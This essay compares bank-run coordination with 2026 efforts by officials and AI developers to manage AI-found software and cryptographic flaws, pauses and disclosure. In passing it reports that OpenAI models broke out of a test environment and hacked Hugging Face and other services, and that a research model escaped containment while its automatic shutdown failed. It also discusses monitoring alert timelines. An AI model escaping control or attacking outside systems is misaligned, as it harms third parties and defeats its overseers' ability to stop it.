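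In June the Five Eyes intelligence agencies, from five English-speaking countries, warned that organisations had months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered attacks (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning in August (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Unlike the agencies, some of these companies sell AI tools for defence, so they gain from a sense of urgency.

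AI could also speed up the defence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. If agents could write, test and install repairs overnight, 14 weeks might shrink to days. Firms would still have to agree on a release date, and each user would have to accept the risk that a repair breaks something else. The DNS repair, for example, did not work properly with some corporate firewalls.

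### Who called the Mythos meeting?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because the model had found hidden software flaws in tests faster than any existing tool or human team. Instead, Anthropic worked with the US government on Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of vetted companies access for defensive purposes.

On Tuesday 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large US banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The officials convened the banks rather than Anthropic, which developed Mythos. Most accounts of the meeting rely on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser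 Kevin Hassett confirmed on television that Bessent and Powell had convened it (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)).

Five banks attended the meeting, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* lists them as Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. The others were already in Washington for a banking group's board meeting and got the call at a dinner early that week, so the officials could gather them very quickly.

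The meeting showed that officials could still reach the right people quickly, but they were asking for much less than the New York Fed had in 1987 or 1998. A bank that strengthens its own defences benefits even if no other bank does the same, so the meeting did not test whether banks would accept a loss for the good of the system.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic published Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). By December, AI had found weaknesses in systems that people relied on, and the companies kept the details secret.

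The public learned of this in a confusing week. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. That same day the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Bitcoin plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and even specialists struggled to tell how serious the problem was (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

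On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to ease concerns with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

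Two rival companies thus gave up the prestige of publishing a major result and coordinated their announcement with the government within days. They may have needed little persuasion, since both use the internet that this cryptography protects and neither would want to be blamed for an attack.

Secrecy will have to last much longer than in 2008. Most users installed the DNS fix within a month, but replacing cryptography can take years. An executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish and set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline up by several years, to the first half of 2027.

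Meanwhile, somebody else may find the same weaknesses. Suppose five other groups are capable of it and each has a 5% chance of succeeding in a given month. The chance that none succeeds by the end of June 2027, almost seven months away, is then only about 17%. These numbers are invented, and the companies have not revealed whether they found the same weaknesses. But two teams succeeded separately within a few months, which suggests that any group with a good enough model could do it. The companies warn that American laboratories are not the only ones that could.

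Officials also had to decide how much to reveal. They could not get thousands of organisations to hurry without announcing that something was wrong, and attackers could learn from the announcement that there was something to find. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods but did not identify any of them as weakened. That hides the weakness from someone who can study only one or two methods, but it may do less to stop someone with enough AI agents to try them all.

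### Orders, requests and a company's own choice

AI developers held back their models several times in 2026, but not always because an official had persuaded them.

| What the company did | Who decided | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models | The US government, by order | 12 June to 1 July |
| OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | At launch |
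| OpenAI paused some training | OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Announced 28 September |

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes both the order and the request. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw the two models. The analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

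The GPT-5.6 case is the closest of the five to official persuasion. OpenAI may have shared the government's concern or hoped for goodwill in return. But it is hard to know how free OpenAI was to refuse, because a government that can use export controls to take a model off the market can apply pressure without making a threat. It is similarly unclear how freely banks bought their governments' bonds during the euro area's debt crisis.

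OpenAI's August pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

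Anthropic did not join in. A few days earlier, it had announced that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, although agreement could be difficult, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

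OpenAI again made the decision itself when it next paused. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. The company then suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had security concerns. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

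OpenAI's pauses show that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, but they are weak evidence that officials could persuade several developers to do so together. A company that has just lost control of a model has good reasons of its own to stop, including the fear of another incident.

The companies came closest to a joint commitment on 29 September, when President Trump hosted them at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord of voluntary commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The four-point accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

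### Which conditions for persuasion held?

Officials dealt with a handful of companies whose leaders they knew and expected to meet again. When Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, commented on the cryptography findings in December, he reminded the companies of their promises in the accord. Officials also had enough time to talk. In past financial crises they used nights and weekends, but in the Mythos and cryptography cases they had time because the developers found the danger first and reported it before anyone is known to have exploited it.

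Promises between AI developers are harder to check than promises between Long-Term Capital Management's creditors. The creditors would all have noticed a missing payment, but Anthropic cannot see whether OpenAI has stopped a training run. Independent audits could help if the auditors are allowed to tell the other companies what they find.

Competition law also complicates cooperation among AI developers. In April, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division said the division wanted to ensure that AI companies followed the rules on sharing information and working together (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). An antitrust lawsuit was filed after Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development, and TechSpot links the lawsuit to that call. OpenAI now argues that developers' collective action should be paired with government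 measures that change companies' incentives and make monitoring easier.

These conditions would matter much less if agents found and used flaws without waiting for people. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July. An official could have phoned OpenAI, but only after someone had noticed the attack and traced it to the company. OpenAI's monitoring system is now meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Pausing when in doubt is the right default, but the two steps together can take an hour, which is a long time when an agent can break into other systems on its own.

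Even that protection covers only companies that choose to have it. Coordinated disclosure depends on whoever finds a flaw being willing to report it and wait. If a criminal's agent finds the flaw, officials have nobody to persuade and may learn of it only from the attack.

### Where the comparison with a bank run breaks down

A standstill can work even if some firms defect, because it needs only part of the market, but a single leak may expose a secret. If each of 150 software makers has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance that all of them keep the secret is 47%. With 16 people at the same odds, it is 92%. An official trying to stop a run should therefore sign up as many firms as possible, while one protecting a secret should tell as few people as possible.

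Publicity also has different effects. Depositors who publicly promise to keep their money in a bank can calm others, but publicly describing a security flaw helps attackers. In December 2026 officials had to avoid telling attackers where to look while reassuring investors who were selling bitcoin.

Waiting does not remove the danger either. Diamond's bank is safe once its depositors stop rushing to withdraw their money, because its assets were sound all along. A software flaw remains until someone repairs it, so a delay helps only if people use the time to repair it. Otherwise, the delay gives attackers more time to find the flaw.

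In the run-or-stay game, a firm that expects the others to stay does best by staying too. A pause in AI development is different, because a developer that expects its rivals to pause might do better by carrying on, since it could take the lead. Archegos's brokers were in a similar position, as each could gain by selling while the others waited. But if an accident at one company would bring public anger and strict rules down on all of them, each developer might prefer to pause as long as the others did. Officials could then help by showing each one that its rivals had really stopped.
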